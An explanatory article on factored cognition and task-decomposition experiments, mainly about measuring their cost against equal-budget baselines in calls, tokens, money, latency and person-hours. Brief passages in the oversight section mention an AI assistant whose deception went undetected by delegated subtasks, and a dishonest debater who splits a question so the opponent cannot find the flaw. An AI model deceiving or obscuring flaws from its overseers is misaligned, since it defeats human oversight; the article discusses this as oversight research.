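# Equal-Cost Baselines and Budget Scaling in Task Decomposition Experiments

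## Decomposition experiments and the hypothesis they test

In a decomposition experiment, many workers, human or AI, solve a hard task together although each sees only a small part of it. One worker divides the task into subtasks, and others answer those and pass their answers back until someone can answer the original question. Ought, a non-profit research lab, ran the best-known early experiments with people between 2018 and 2020. Researchers now run similar experiments with language models. Both the human and AI experiments test whether many small pieces of work can equal or beat the work of someone who sees the whole task.

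### A task divided into a tree

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a worker who receives the question "What is 351 * 5019?" She may reply at once or ask subquestions first. She asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Her last subquestion adds these to the remaining 5019, as 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019. She gives the answer, 1,761,669, as her reply to the original question. A different person handles each subquestion, and any of them could have divided it further.

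These questions and answers form a tree. Each subtask is a node, and the worker at a node sees only that subtask and the answers that come back to it. The person who multiplies 50 by 5019 doesn't know that someone wants 351 times 5019. This hardly matters for arithmetic, but it matters a good deal for another task on Ought's list, reading a book and explaining why someone in it did something, because nobody can read a book in a few minutes and the reasons may be chapters apart. To address this, Ought proposes pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of text. A worker can open a pointer, read a few sentences and pass the unopened rest to someone else. Together, the workers can then handle a text that none of them has read in full.

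Many AI systems with several agents do not work like this. If five agents all read the whole task and then argue about it, they have not divided it, and their score is at best indirect evidence about decomposition. Some recent systems come close to the tree. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained one language model to hand subtasks to fresh copies of itself, with a cap on the depth of the tree and on the number of steps each copy may take. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), one set of instructions has a planner split a puzzle into self-contained questions, and the model that answers one of them never sees the whole puzzle. Each system needs checking, though, because a system can divide the work without hiding the whole task from the copies. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, define a model that calls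 itself on subtasks in separate contexts, but they also allow a variant in which every copy sees the original prompt.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer, which is enough to look things up and weigh a few considerations but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. That person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers appear immediately. Each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on. The question is which problems would still be out of reach. The optimistic answer, called the factored cognition hypothesis, is that people can do complex thinking by combining enough small, mostly context-free pieces of work, even if none of the workers knows the big picture.

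Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* restates this as a problem of algorithm design. Let H be a helpful person with a computer science degree and no other special knowledge, who is available for 15 minutes and then leaves for good. H receives text and must type an answer within that time, so one can treat H as a function from text to text. An algorithm f(x, n) takes a task x and a number n, makes at most n calls to H with any amount of ordinary computation in between, and returns a solution. The simplest version makes one call and returns H(x). Calls can also form a chain, in which each H continues from the previous one's notes, roughly as in the relay that Ought ran with programmers. In a tree, H can make further calls to H. The multiplication above needs four calls (n = 4), one for the original question and one for each subquestion.

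Assuming that all workers try their best and have the same background knowledge also simplifies the problem. Real participants differ in effort and knowledge, so an experiment with people can fail for reasons unrelated to decomposition.

Ought calls a mechanism scalable if its solutions get better as its resources grow. Resources include hours of human work and the quality of any machine learning components. A better solution is one that better serves the interests of whoever set the task. With a scalable mechanism, someone who cares about a question could buy a better answer by paying for more hours of work.

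Ought also wanted something much stronger. It first asks whether one simple algorithm f exists such that, for every task x and every rival method g, some number n of calls makes f(x, n) at least as good as g. Ought concedes that this is not a precise technical question. For complex tasks, a person can't look at two solutions and tell which is better, so "at least as good" has no agreed test. Either f or g could also have solutions to particular tasks built in. Ought considers defining quality by what people would expect to conclude if they thought for longer, but a process for thinking longer is more or less what it is trying to design. So it settles for asking informally whether people can solve any cognitive problem, to any level of quality, by composing enough short, mostly context-free tasks in the right way.

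Ought thinks it reasonable to expect that the strong version of the hypothesis is false. If it were true, H plus a simple algorithm could match every institution and tool that humanity might ever develop, and workers who each stay for 15 minutes could together do any task that now takes a person years of learning. Ought still keeps the strong version as an aim, partly because the attempt may turn up methods that scale well up to some limit. Even if the strong version were true, it would not limit cost, because n can depend on the task and the rival method and has no upper bound.

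Without any limit on n, the tree becomes HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The name comes from Paul Christiano, the researcher whose work Ought's taxonomy mostly reviews. HCH is a person who can consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can run HCH, but Ought wanted guarantees about systems that people can run. The ideal guarantee was that, for any task and any achievable quality, some finite amount of computation would reach that quality.

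### How a budget moves down a tree

A finite tree needs a rule for how much each node may use. In the scheme Ought describes, which Christiano had already used in code, each node has a budget. When a worker asks a subquestion, she sets the maximum it may use. The answer comes back with the amount actually used, and she subtracts only that amount from her own budget.

Suppose the top worker in the multiplication example starts with 10 calls. She uses one herself, which leaves 9, and allows up to 4 for 300 × 5019. The worker who gets that subquestion asks someone else for 3 × 5019 and appends two zeros. This uses 2 calls, so the other 2 return to the top worker, who now has 7. The two remaining subquestions take one call each, leaving 5 unused. A report on such an experiment should make clear whether it gives the number of calls allowed, here 10, or the number used, here 5.

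The experiment also needs a rule for whether H's 15 minutes keep running while she waits for answers. If they do, everyone below her has to finish within them, which defeats the purpose of delegating. If the clock stops, she gets extra time to think. As a compromise, Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a new worker take over the node whenever an answer comes back, with written notes as the only memory. Under that rule, the top node of the original multiplication takes four people instead of one, and the whole tree takes seven.

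### Why oversight researchers care

Developers train AI models partly on human judgements of the models' answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes how this feedback can reward behaviour that only looks correct once models surpass the people who supervise them. If small steps that a person can check combine into strong answers, people could train or check systems that know more than they do. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on the same idea, which it calls amplified oversight, to break any question that is too hard for people to supervise into smaller ones that they can. The plan presents people's ability to supervise the smaller questions as a hypothesis.

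A tree large enough to be useful would probably take too much work to run for every question, so the proposal is to train a model to imitate it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call this procedure iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of a model, whose answers are random at first. The model then trains on these questions and answers and becomes a slightly better assistant, which helps the person give slightly better answers in the next round. Each round involves only one level of division, but the gains accumulate, and if all goes well the final model approximates an exponentially large team. It answers directly and need not follow the steps of the tree.

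Their experiments used five toy algorithmic tasks and a hand-written program in place of a person, so they did not test whether people can divide interesting real tasks. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

Dividing a task can also fail in known ways. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a 2026 experiment in which delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The problem is worse when a participant is dishonest. In recursive debate, two AI systems break a problem into parts until a human judge can decide one of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*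 (2025) addresses a weakness in this method that lets a dishonest debater break an easy question into parts so hard that the opponent cannot find the flaw, even knowing that there is one.

### Dividing the work and dividing the checking

In factored generation, participants divide a task, delegate the pieces and assemble a solution from the results. Ought began with this type of experiment and in March 2019 switched to factored evaluation, in which someone else supplies the candidate answers and participants share only the work of judging them. For example, if the task is to list all the nouns in a sentence, participants in factored generation have to produce the list, while those in factored evaluation have to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer.

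Ought gave several reasons for the switch. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If experts or trained models can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use those answers as they are. A judgement about which answer is better can also serve directly as a reward for training a model, while a demonstration shows the intended behaviour but doesn't show how bad a near miss is. Finally, generation trees turned out to be extremely large for tasks of any interesting complexity.

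Evaluation trees also grew large. Ought reports an extreme case that ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments across 22 participants, and never produced a decision at the top. Ought responded by changing the experiment so that the two competing experts, one honest and one malicious, agree to explore a single path down the tree. Ought (2020) then had each judge assess one step of an argument about a film review, and hoped to show over time that accuracy rises with the depth of the tree.

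The two types of result support different conclusions. When an evaluation tree picks the right answer, someone outside the tree wrote that answer, often with access to the whole text. The tree's success is evidence that it can check such answers, which may be all that oversight needs, but only weak evidence that a tree could have produced them.

### Reach and price

Whether a tree can reach a given quality on any budget is easily confused with how large a budget it needs to do so, compared with another way of doing the same task.

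Yang and colleagues proved that a recursive model whose individual contexts have a length proportional to S can solve any problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S. A standard language model, which keeps all its reasoning in one sequence, would need a context of exponential length for the same problems. Small contexts therefore do not by themselves make a computable problem unsolvable. However, the theorem assumes that S is at least the length of the input, so it does not cover a worker who cannot read the whole book. It also concerns problems for which an algorithm already exists, and the proof simulates that algorithm in small steps. Nobody has such an algorithm for investing $100,000 to do the most social good, another task on Ought's list.

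In the most striking practical demonstration, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes more than a million moves, giving each call only the information for its own move. In earlier tests, reasoning models working on the whole puzzle had almost always failed beyond five or six disks, so dividing the task clearly extended what the models could do. But this result has a similar limit, because the researchers fixed the steps in advance. They describe the automatic discovery of good decompositions as an open question. As of October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* also treats it as an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed.

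Decomposition can require a lot of work even on problems it is certain to be able to solve. The construction of Yang and colleagues may need exponentially deep recursion, and it can repeat the same subtasks many times unless the answers are stored. Guarding against errors adds more work. If 100 nodes must all be right and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole tree is right only about 37% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues dealt with this by sampling answers to each step until one led every other by a set number of votes, which improves reliability but requires extra calls. With human workers, the totals quickly become impractical. One person with 100 assistants, each of whom has 100 more, makes 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work at 15 minutes each.

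Christiano and colleagues accept that dividing a problem can be much less efficient than considering it whole. For their purpose, the collaboration only has to help at all. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from them. That seems right for training, where the finished model no longer has to run the tree. Efficiency matters more to someone who wants one good answer and could instead give a single worker ten times as long. An experiment that gives a tree ten times the resources of a single worker can show that the tree reaches a better answer, but not whether the division or the extra resources made the difference.

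## Counting the cost of a tree in hours, calls and tokens

A fair test of a tree needs an equal-cost baseline, which is another way of doing the same task on the same budget. Researchers have measured that budget in person-hours, calls, dollars, waiting time and tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. A tree can use little of one of these and a lot of another.

### A tree with 13 nodes

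Suppose a language model has to answer a question about a 6,000-token document. The top node splits the question into three subtasks, the worker on each subtask splits it into three more, and nine leaves each read one slice of the document. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes. Each leaf makes one model call. Each of the other four nodes makes two, one to write its subquestions and one to combine the answers, so the whole tree takes 17 calls.

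Every call reads an 800-token prompt and writes 300 tokens. At a leaf, the prompt includes the slice of the document. On its second call, a node also reads its first output and the three answers, which adds 1,200 tokens. The tree therefore reads 17 × 800 + 4 × 1,200 = 18,400 tokens and writes 17 × 300 = 5,100. The alternative is one direct call, which reads 6,800 tokens (an 800-token prompt plus the whole document) and writes 2,000.

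Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so output costs five times as much as input, which is a common ratio.

| Unit | Tree | Direct call | Tree divided by direct call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Total tokens | 23,500 | 8,800 | 2.7 |
| Output tokens | 5,100 | 2,000 | 2.55 |
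| Money | 35 cents | 13 cents | 2.6 |
| Output tokens along the longest chain | 1,500 | 2,000 | 0.75 |

The last row stands for waiting time. Calls that don't need each other's results can run in parallel, so the wait depends on the longest chain of calls in which each needs the result of the one before. Here that chain has five calls: the top node, a node below it, a leaf, and then the same two nodes again on the way back up.

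The baseline's budget depends heavily on which row the experimenter matches. Matching calls gives the baseline 17 direct calls, which use more than six times as many tokens as the tree. Matching tokens or money allows two direct calls, with some budget left over. Matching the longest chain doesn't allow a single complete call, because the direct call would have to stop after 1,500 of its 2,000 tokens. A tree that beats two direct calls may well lose to 17, so the choice of unit can change which method wins.

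### Person-hours and elapsed time

If people worked through the same tree at 15 minutes per call, they would spend 4¼ person-hours on it. With enough people available, they would have the answer after five successive calls, or 75 minutes. Someone working alone for 4¼ hours would use the same number of person-hours but finish three hours later. Finishing in 75 minutes requires nine people to work on the leaves at the same time, and paying all nine for the full 75 minutes means paying for 11¼ hours to get 4¼ hours of work.

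When tasks run in parallel, the sum of the agents' working hours measures the total work done, not how long the experiment took. *FilingLoop* (2026), a test of AI agents that review company disclosures, makes this point about its own figures.

Early reports on human trees don't make clear whether they count person-hours or hours on the clock. Ought held seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, for a total of about 50 participant-hours, including time spent discussing strategy. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Ought found that a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes takes at least 1 to 2 hours in a tree. If these are person-hours, the tree's overhead factor, which is the cost of solving a task with a tree divided by the cost of solving it undivided, is at least about 12. If they are hours on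 the clock with several people working, the factor could be much higher.

A reported total can also measure the time allowed rather than the time used. In Ought's relay experiments, where programmers worked on a problem one after another for up to 10 minutes each, 281 attempts came to "about 47 hours". That is almost exactly 281 times 10 minutes, which suggests that Ought counted the limit and not the minutes people worked.

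Ought later preferred limits on text over limits on time. Giving people 90 seconds per node forced them to divide the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. The alternative was to let each node read and write at most 400 characters. This keeps the pieces small but doesn't limit the time spent on them. Someone could think about 400 characters for an hour, so experimenters who limit text still have to time their workers.

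### Calls, tokens and hidden reasoning

Ought's formula f(x, n) counts calls, which is reasonable when the same kind of worker spends at most 15 minutes on each call. Calls to a language model vary much more in size. A node may also need many calls, because an agent's software usually calls the model again at each step.

If every call in the 13-node tree wrote 600 tokens instead of 300, the tree would still take 17 calls, but its total tokens would rise from 23,500 to 33,400. Most text in a tree costs money twice, once when a node writes it and again when a later call reads it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) includes this cost in a theory of groups of agents on a fixed budget. Longer messages preserve more information, but use up the budget and reduce the number of answers that fit into one context. The theory's trees combine votes on a single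 question instead of dividing it, but the trade-off applies to both kinds of tree.

Output tokens measure how much the model writes but not how much it reads. The term is also ambiguous. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates output, defined as the final response to the user, from input, reasoning, communication between agents, and material from outside sources. By that definition, the 13-node tree has an output of 300 tokens, but a provider would bill for 5,100.

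Total tokens avoid that ambiguity, but they are comparable only between runs of the same model. Anthropic warns that its models from Opus 4.7 onwards may divide the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones. A baseline run on an older model could therefore record fewer tokens for the same document.

Reasoning models generate text that the user never sees. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows a call with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were hidden reasoning, so counting only the visible answer would miss 86% of the output. If the direct call and every call in the 13-node tree each wrote an additional 1,000 hidden tokens, the tree's output would rise to 22,100 tokens and the direct call's to 3,000, raising the ratio from 2.55 to 7.4. Providers usually include reasoning in the output count already, so adding it separately would count it twice. *Agent-Controlled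 Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) avoids this error.

Nobody outside the provider can easily check the number of hidden reasoning tokens. *CoIn* (2025), which proposes a way to audit it, says that hidden reasoning often makes up most of the cost. Hidden reasoning also interferes with caps on individual nodes. OpenAI warns that a model can reach its output limit while still reasoning, so the user may pay and get no visible answer. The company recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first. An experimenter who limits each node to a few hundred tokens to keep the work small could therefore pay for many empty replies.

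### Repeated text at a discount

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the software has to resend the whole context each time. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) estimates that if each of T turns adds m tokens, an agent that rereads its whole history processes about m × T(T + 1)/2 tokens. With ten turns of 300 tokens, the agent processes 16,500 tokens, although the history is only 3,000 tokens long.

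Providers charge less for this repetition. Under prompt caching, which *Silent and Costly* (2026) describes, the provider stores its work on a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. The match has to start at the beginning, so identical text after a different opening gets no discount. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes the price of a call as

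C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O

where R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the number written to it, U the other input and O the output, each multiplied by its own price. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, cache reads on Fable 5.2 cost 2.5% of the normal input price, while text written to the cache for five minutes costs 25% more than normal.

With discounts this large, total token counts are a poor guide to cost. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests ordinary agents, not trees, on an archive of scanned financial records. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 2.5 million tokens per attempt and cost $1.56. Cache reads made up 93% of the tokens but only about 30% of the bill. GPT-6.1 Sol used more tokens, about 2.8 million, but cost $0.62.

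Caching can also reverse the comparison between a tree and a single worker. Suppose the single worker in the example spreads its 2,000 output tokens over ten steps and rereads everything at each step. It then uses 79,000 tokens in total, more than three times as many as the tree. But most of these are cache reads, so at Fable 5.2 prices the ten steps cost about 18 cents, half as much as the tree.

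The tree gains little from caching because its workers receive different text. Only the four nodes that resume send the same opening twice, so caching would save about 5%, if the provider caches such short prompts. If every call also received the whole document, as in the variant that Yang and colleagues allow, the tree's input would total 120,400 tokens, and caching would cut its cost from $1.17 to about $0.43. The discount therefore favours systems that show every worker the whole task, which an experiment on decomposition has to rule out.

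Papers can show how caching affects cost by publishing several counts of the same runs. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports the dollars billed, all tokens, and all tokens except cache reads. It also recalculates the cost as if every input token had been billed at full price, and as if every one had come from the cache. *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, a project with many agents, logged only total input and output tokens, so its researchers had to estimate the savings from caching afterwards.

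### Waiting for the longest chain

The 13-node tree finishes sooner than the direct call only because its subtasks are independent. In the multiplication example, the top worker requested one product at a time. If every delegating node here sent each subquestion only after receiving the previous answer, it would need four calls instead of two. The tree would then make 25 calls in sequence and generate 7,500 tokens, 3.75 times as many as the direct call.

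Counting tokens along the chain only approximates time, because each call also adds a delay before its first token, and the tree incurs that delay five times. Caching reduces cost more than delay. In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), it cut the cost of agent sessions by 41% to 80% across four models, but the time to first token by only 6% to 31%.

Users can also pay for speed with Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2, which doubles the price and produces output up to 2.5 times as fast. In fast mode, the direct call would cost 27 cents and could finish in the time it takes to generate 800 tokens at normal speed. The tree costs 35 cents and takes as long as generating 1,500 tokens, so it could lose its only advantage in the table, speed, to a cheaper direct call. For users who can wait, Anthropic halves the price of work that it may process in batches, but a tree that used batches throughout would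 have to wait for five of them in a row.

### Declaring the units first

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes that researchers stop looking for a single measure and record six quantities for both systems:

1. thinking tokens, meaning those written as hidden or scratchpad reasoning
2. total tokens, input and output, over all calls
3. money
4. delay, with a statement of whether it is summed call time or time along the longest chain
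5. the number of independent attempts
6. uses of outside tools and checkers

Researchers compare hours, calls and tokens separately and never add them up. For each, they state whether the experiment controlled it, matched it approximately, measured it without matching it, or left it out. PACE logs calls separately from independent attempts. This distinction matters for trees because the nine leaves in the example answer different questions, so they don't count as nine attempts at the task.

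The paper's experiment shows that call and token counts can diverge. Five copies of a model debated each question for three rounds, which took 15 calls. The debate used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers because the copies kept rereading each other's messages. This debate was not a tree, since all five copies saw the whole question.

No experiment can hold all six quantities equal, so PACE requires researchers to declare, before seeing any outcomes, which ones they will match. Otherwise they could look at the scores and then choose the unit that favors their system. In the example, someone who likes the tree can cite the longest chain, while a critic can cite the 17 calls.

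The resources that researchers declare also determine what a result can prove. Under PACE, a system can be credited with a gain over a baseline only if the baseline had at least as much of every declared resource. A gain can be ruled out only if the baseline matches or beats the system while using no more of any declared resource. Suppose the researchers declare only total tokens. The tree uses 23,500, two direct calls use 17,600, and three use 26,400. If the tree beats three direct calls, it can be credited with a gain over them. If it fails to beat two, a gain is ruled out. If it beats two but loses to three, the result is inconclusive. If the researchers also declare delay, two direct calls can no longer rule out a gain, because they take longer than the tree even when run in parallel. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies the same rule to nine published studies of multi-agent systems.

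### Putting people and models on one scale

Comparing people with models requires a common unit, because human work is measured in hours and model work in tokens. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests converting both into dollars (METR, 2026). It also defines an expenditure horizon, the dollar amount of spending at which people and an AI agent make the same progress.

*AlphaEval* (2026) calculates the cost of human work by multiplying the hourly wage by the number of hours and, for the United States, by 1.3 to cover benefits such as healthcare and paid leave. Someone who earns $40 an hour then costs $52 an hour. At that rate, the human version of the 13-node tree, which takes 4¼ person-hours, costs $221. The model's version costs 35 cents, so the $52 for one hour of human work would pay for about 148 of the model's trees.

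Researchers also have to choose a wage to convert hours into dollars, and *AlphaEval* gives a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile for each occupation. The choice matters most when different people work on the tree and the baseline. If an expert earns twice as much as the tree's workers, the expert gets half as many hours when budgets are matched in dollars as when they are matched in person-hours.

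The choice of unit affects the comparison even when the task isn't divided. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with hired workers on the same tasks. The agents took 88.6% less time and 96.6% fewer actions, so the workers took about 9 times as long and 29 times as many actions. The workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, about 26 and 10 times the $0.94 and $2.39 that one agent framework cost with two different models. These averages cover all the tasks, whether or not the work was good enough.

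Converting hours of human work directly into tokens, without going through dollars, is risky because a rate based on average tasks could be badly wrong for a particular one. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real programming problems for which experts had estimated the time a developer would need. The time estimates correlated only modestly with token use (rank correlation 0.32). About 11% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

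Dollar results also go out of date when prices change. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the same 18,400 input and 5,100 output tokens would have cost 44 cents, and the cost of an hour of human work would have covered 118 trees instead of 148. The cost ratio of the tree to the direct call stays at 2.6 because input and output prices fell by the same proportion.

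Other price changes do affect that ratio. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists double the input price for long prompts on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic charges five times the usual rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 for prompts above 100,000 tokens. Reading a 120,000-token document costs 6 cents on Haiku in one call but only 1.2 cents in slices, before the cost of instructions and of combining the answers. A surcharge like this gives trees an advantage unrelated to the quality of their reasoning. In October 2025, Anthropic also had separate rates for requests above 200,000 tokens, which it has since dropped for most of its models. Later readers can recalculate the cost if an experiment reports tokens of each type, with the price list and its date, but not if it reports only a dollar total.

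### Costs that often go missing

These figures leave out the work done before the first call, which includes writing the instructions and, with people, training the workers. Ought found that it needed a mostly stable group who could become skilled at dividing questions. It is sensible to spread these set-up costs over the tasks they serve. Ten hours of writing instructions at $52 an hour come to $520. Over 100 questions this adds $5.20 to each, about 15 times the price of the tree's tokens, while over 10,000 questions it adds about 5 cents. If both sides receive similar preparation, researchers can report it separately. If a carefully tuned tree is compared with a hastily written direct prompt, token counts will not include the difference in effort.

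The same test applies to building the tree. Meyerson and colleagues fixed the steps of their Towers of Hanoi puzzle in advance, and the same design works for every puzzle of that kind, so the time spent on it counts as set-up. When a researcher divides each new question by hand, that time counts toward the question's total.

Set-up also includes the designs that didn't work. In a checklist, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks researchers to disclose the resources they used to search for a good arrangement of agents, including the failures. The search can also produce false gains. In a simulation where none of 20 arrangements was really better, ignoring the search led to a false claim of a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a nested procedure that keeps choosing separate from testing.

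Each task's budget should also include other recurring costs, such as scheduling and tools. Ought at first expected human managers to decide who should work on what, but found this harder than it had thought and built an automatic scheduler. A manager's time counts towards each tree, as do the tokens of a model that assigns the work. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches on their current models, so one search at each of the nine leaves would add 9 cents to a 35-cent tree, plus the cost of reading the results. *FilingLoop* charges its agents for shared services and for the calls that recover from errors. Marking answers after the experiment isn't part of either method, so its cost should count only if the marks help to choose the answer.

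Failed runs are easy to leave out of an average cost. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) includes them by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. This suits tasks like programming, where the user can run a test to find out whether to try again. The measure understates the cost of a method whose failures nobody can recognise. Costs also vary between successful runs. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on the same problem. The most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and some differed by up to 30 times. A single run is therefore a poor estimate of a tree's cost.

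Expert help inside the tree is the hardest part to count. To save time, Ought introduced oracles, people with unlimited budgets and full background information who directly answer the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. If an oracle replaced one of the three main branches of the 13-node tree, the count would drop from 17 calls to 12. The total for that run should include the oracle's time. But an estimate for the same tree without experts has to add back the five missing calls and assume that ordinary workers would have answered that branch correctly.

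## Comparison with one worker and with independent workers who vote

The simplest baseline for a tree is a single unassisted worker, who attempts the whole task within one node's limits, such as 15 minutes or 400 characters. Ought writes this as the single call H(x). If a tree of such workers gives better answers than H(x), it does something that one worker cannot do within those limits. That may be enough for iterated amplification, but it doesn't show that dividing the task caused the improvement, because the 13-node tree makes 17 calls and the unassisted worker makes one.

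### GPT-3 with and without intermediate steps

EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an early test of factored cognition on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The tasks were nested calculations such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. Given ten examples, GPT-3 either answered directly or first wrote out the intermediate steps, working from the innermost brackets outwards. A calculation's depth is the minimum number of operations that must be done in sequence.

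| Depth | Steps written out | Direct answer | Direct answer after padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 13.90% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 2.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 1.45% |

Writing out the steps made GPT-3 about four times as accurate at depth 1 and eleven times as accurate at depth 3. But it also allowed more computation, since the model could write up to 256 tokens with steps, while a direct answer was a single value. EleutherAI tried to control for this by adding blank spaces before the answer until the text was as long as the version with steps. The spaces made the model slightly less accurate, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Still, reading blanks is a poor use of computation, and none of the three conditions tested a better one, such as making several attempts at the answer.

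One model wrote all the steps with the whole expression in view, so this was not a tree either. A second experiment, which came closer, defined a function h in terms of two values of g, and g in terms of two values of f. Some calls to GPT-3 listed the values needed and others combined them. Dividing the work this way gave accuracy of 22.0%, 5.7% and 0.9% at depths 1, 2 and 3, against 2.8%, 0.6% and zero for direct answers. Computing h takes two values of g and four of f, so the divided version needs at least seven calls where the direct version needs one.

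Intermediate steps didn't help with MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer choices each. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI suspects that the individual steps were still too hard for the model.

### Votes as a control for spending

In a vote baseline, several workers each attempt the whole task independently, and the most common answer wins. Researchers call this self-consistency when the workers are samples from one language model. The workers never see each other's answers, so any improvement over one worker comes from repetition.

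Taking a majority vote among independent workers can improve accuracy a lot. If a question has two possible answers and each worker is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each worker is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses an accounting identity to separate what repetition buys from what organisation adds. Applied to a tree, it reads:

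tree − one worker = (tree − best independent work) + (best independent work − one worker)

Each term is an accuracy, and "best independent work" means the highest accuracy that workers could reach on the tree's budget without communicating. The first bracket is the part due to organisation, and it can be negative. The second is the gain that the extra budget could have produced without communication. Researchers can't observe the best independent work directly, so they substitute the accuracy of the vote they ran. If that vote stayed within the tree's budget, the true best is at least as high, so the substitution can overstate the contribution of organisation but not understate it.

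Published results on debate show how much the choice of baseline matters. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own before a final vote. They tested two small models on seven benchmarks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports an average accuracy over the 14 combinations of 0.670 for one run and 0.715 for the debate, an apparent gain of 0.045. A simple vote among the five initial answers scored 0.747. Answering five times and voting therefore gained 0.076 over one run, and debating lost 0.031 of that gain.

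Although debate scored lower than the vote on average, it beat the vote in six of the 14 combinations, tied in one and lost in seven. A single arithmetic test, where the vote scored 0.990 and debate 0.760, accounts for about half of the average loss. It would be fairer to conclude that debate added no reliable benefit than that it does harm. Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical model as an explanation. In it, a debater's chance of moving towards an answer is proportional to the number of peers who hold it, so debate does not change the debater's expected belief in the right answer, and any expected gain in accuracy comes from the vote.

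### How many votes a budget buys

Five votes cost far less than a debate among five agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as a debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, counting their independent first answers as round one. A sample consists of a prompt and an answer, and r is the answer's share of the tokens. If each agent reads only the other agents' latest messages, the number is

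k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term counts the answers the agents write. The second counts the messages they read, since in every round after the first, each of the K agents reads K − 1 messages. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples, although it makes only ten calls.

Choi and colleagues don't count the first answers as a round, so their two-round debate has three rounds in this formula. At r = 0.5, it would cost at least as much as 35 samples, while the vote that beat it used five samples.

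Researchers can divide a tree's total tokens or dollars by those of one unassisted attempt to find how many attempts would use the same budget. If an unassisted worker has the same limits as a leaf in the 13-node tree, it reads 800 tokens and writes 300 per attempt. The tree's 23,500 tokens would then cover about 21.4 attempts, and its 35 cents would pay for about 19.1.

Under PACE's directional rule for crediting gains, a vote of 19 workers rules out a gain for the tree if it does as well as the tree, but the tree earns no credit for beating it. To earn credit, the tree must beat a vote of at least 22 workers, which uses at least as many tokens and costs at least as much money as the tree. Even then, the gain is only over that vote, and a better way of spending the budget on independent workers might still beat the tree.

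*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. Both scored 0.739 when the team had two to three times as much computation, so the budgets don't need to be matched more closely to rule out a gain from the team in this experiment.

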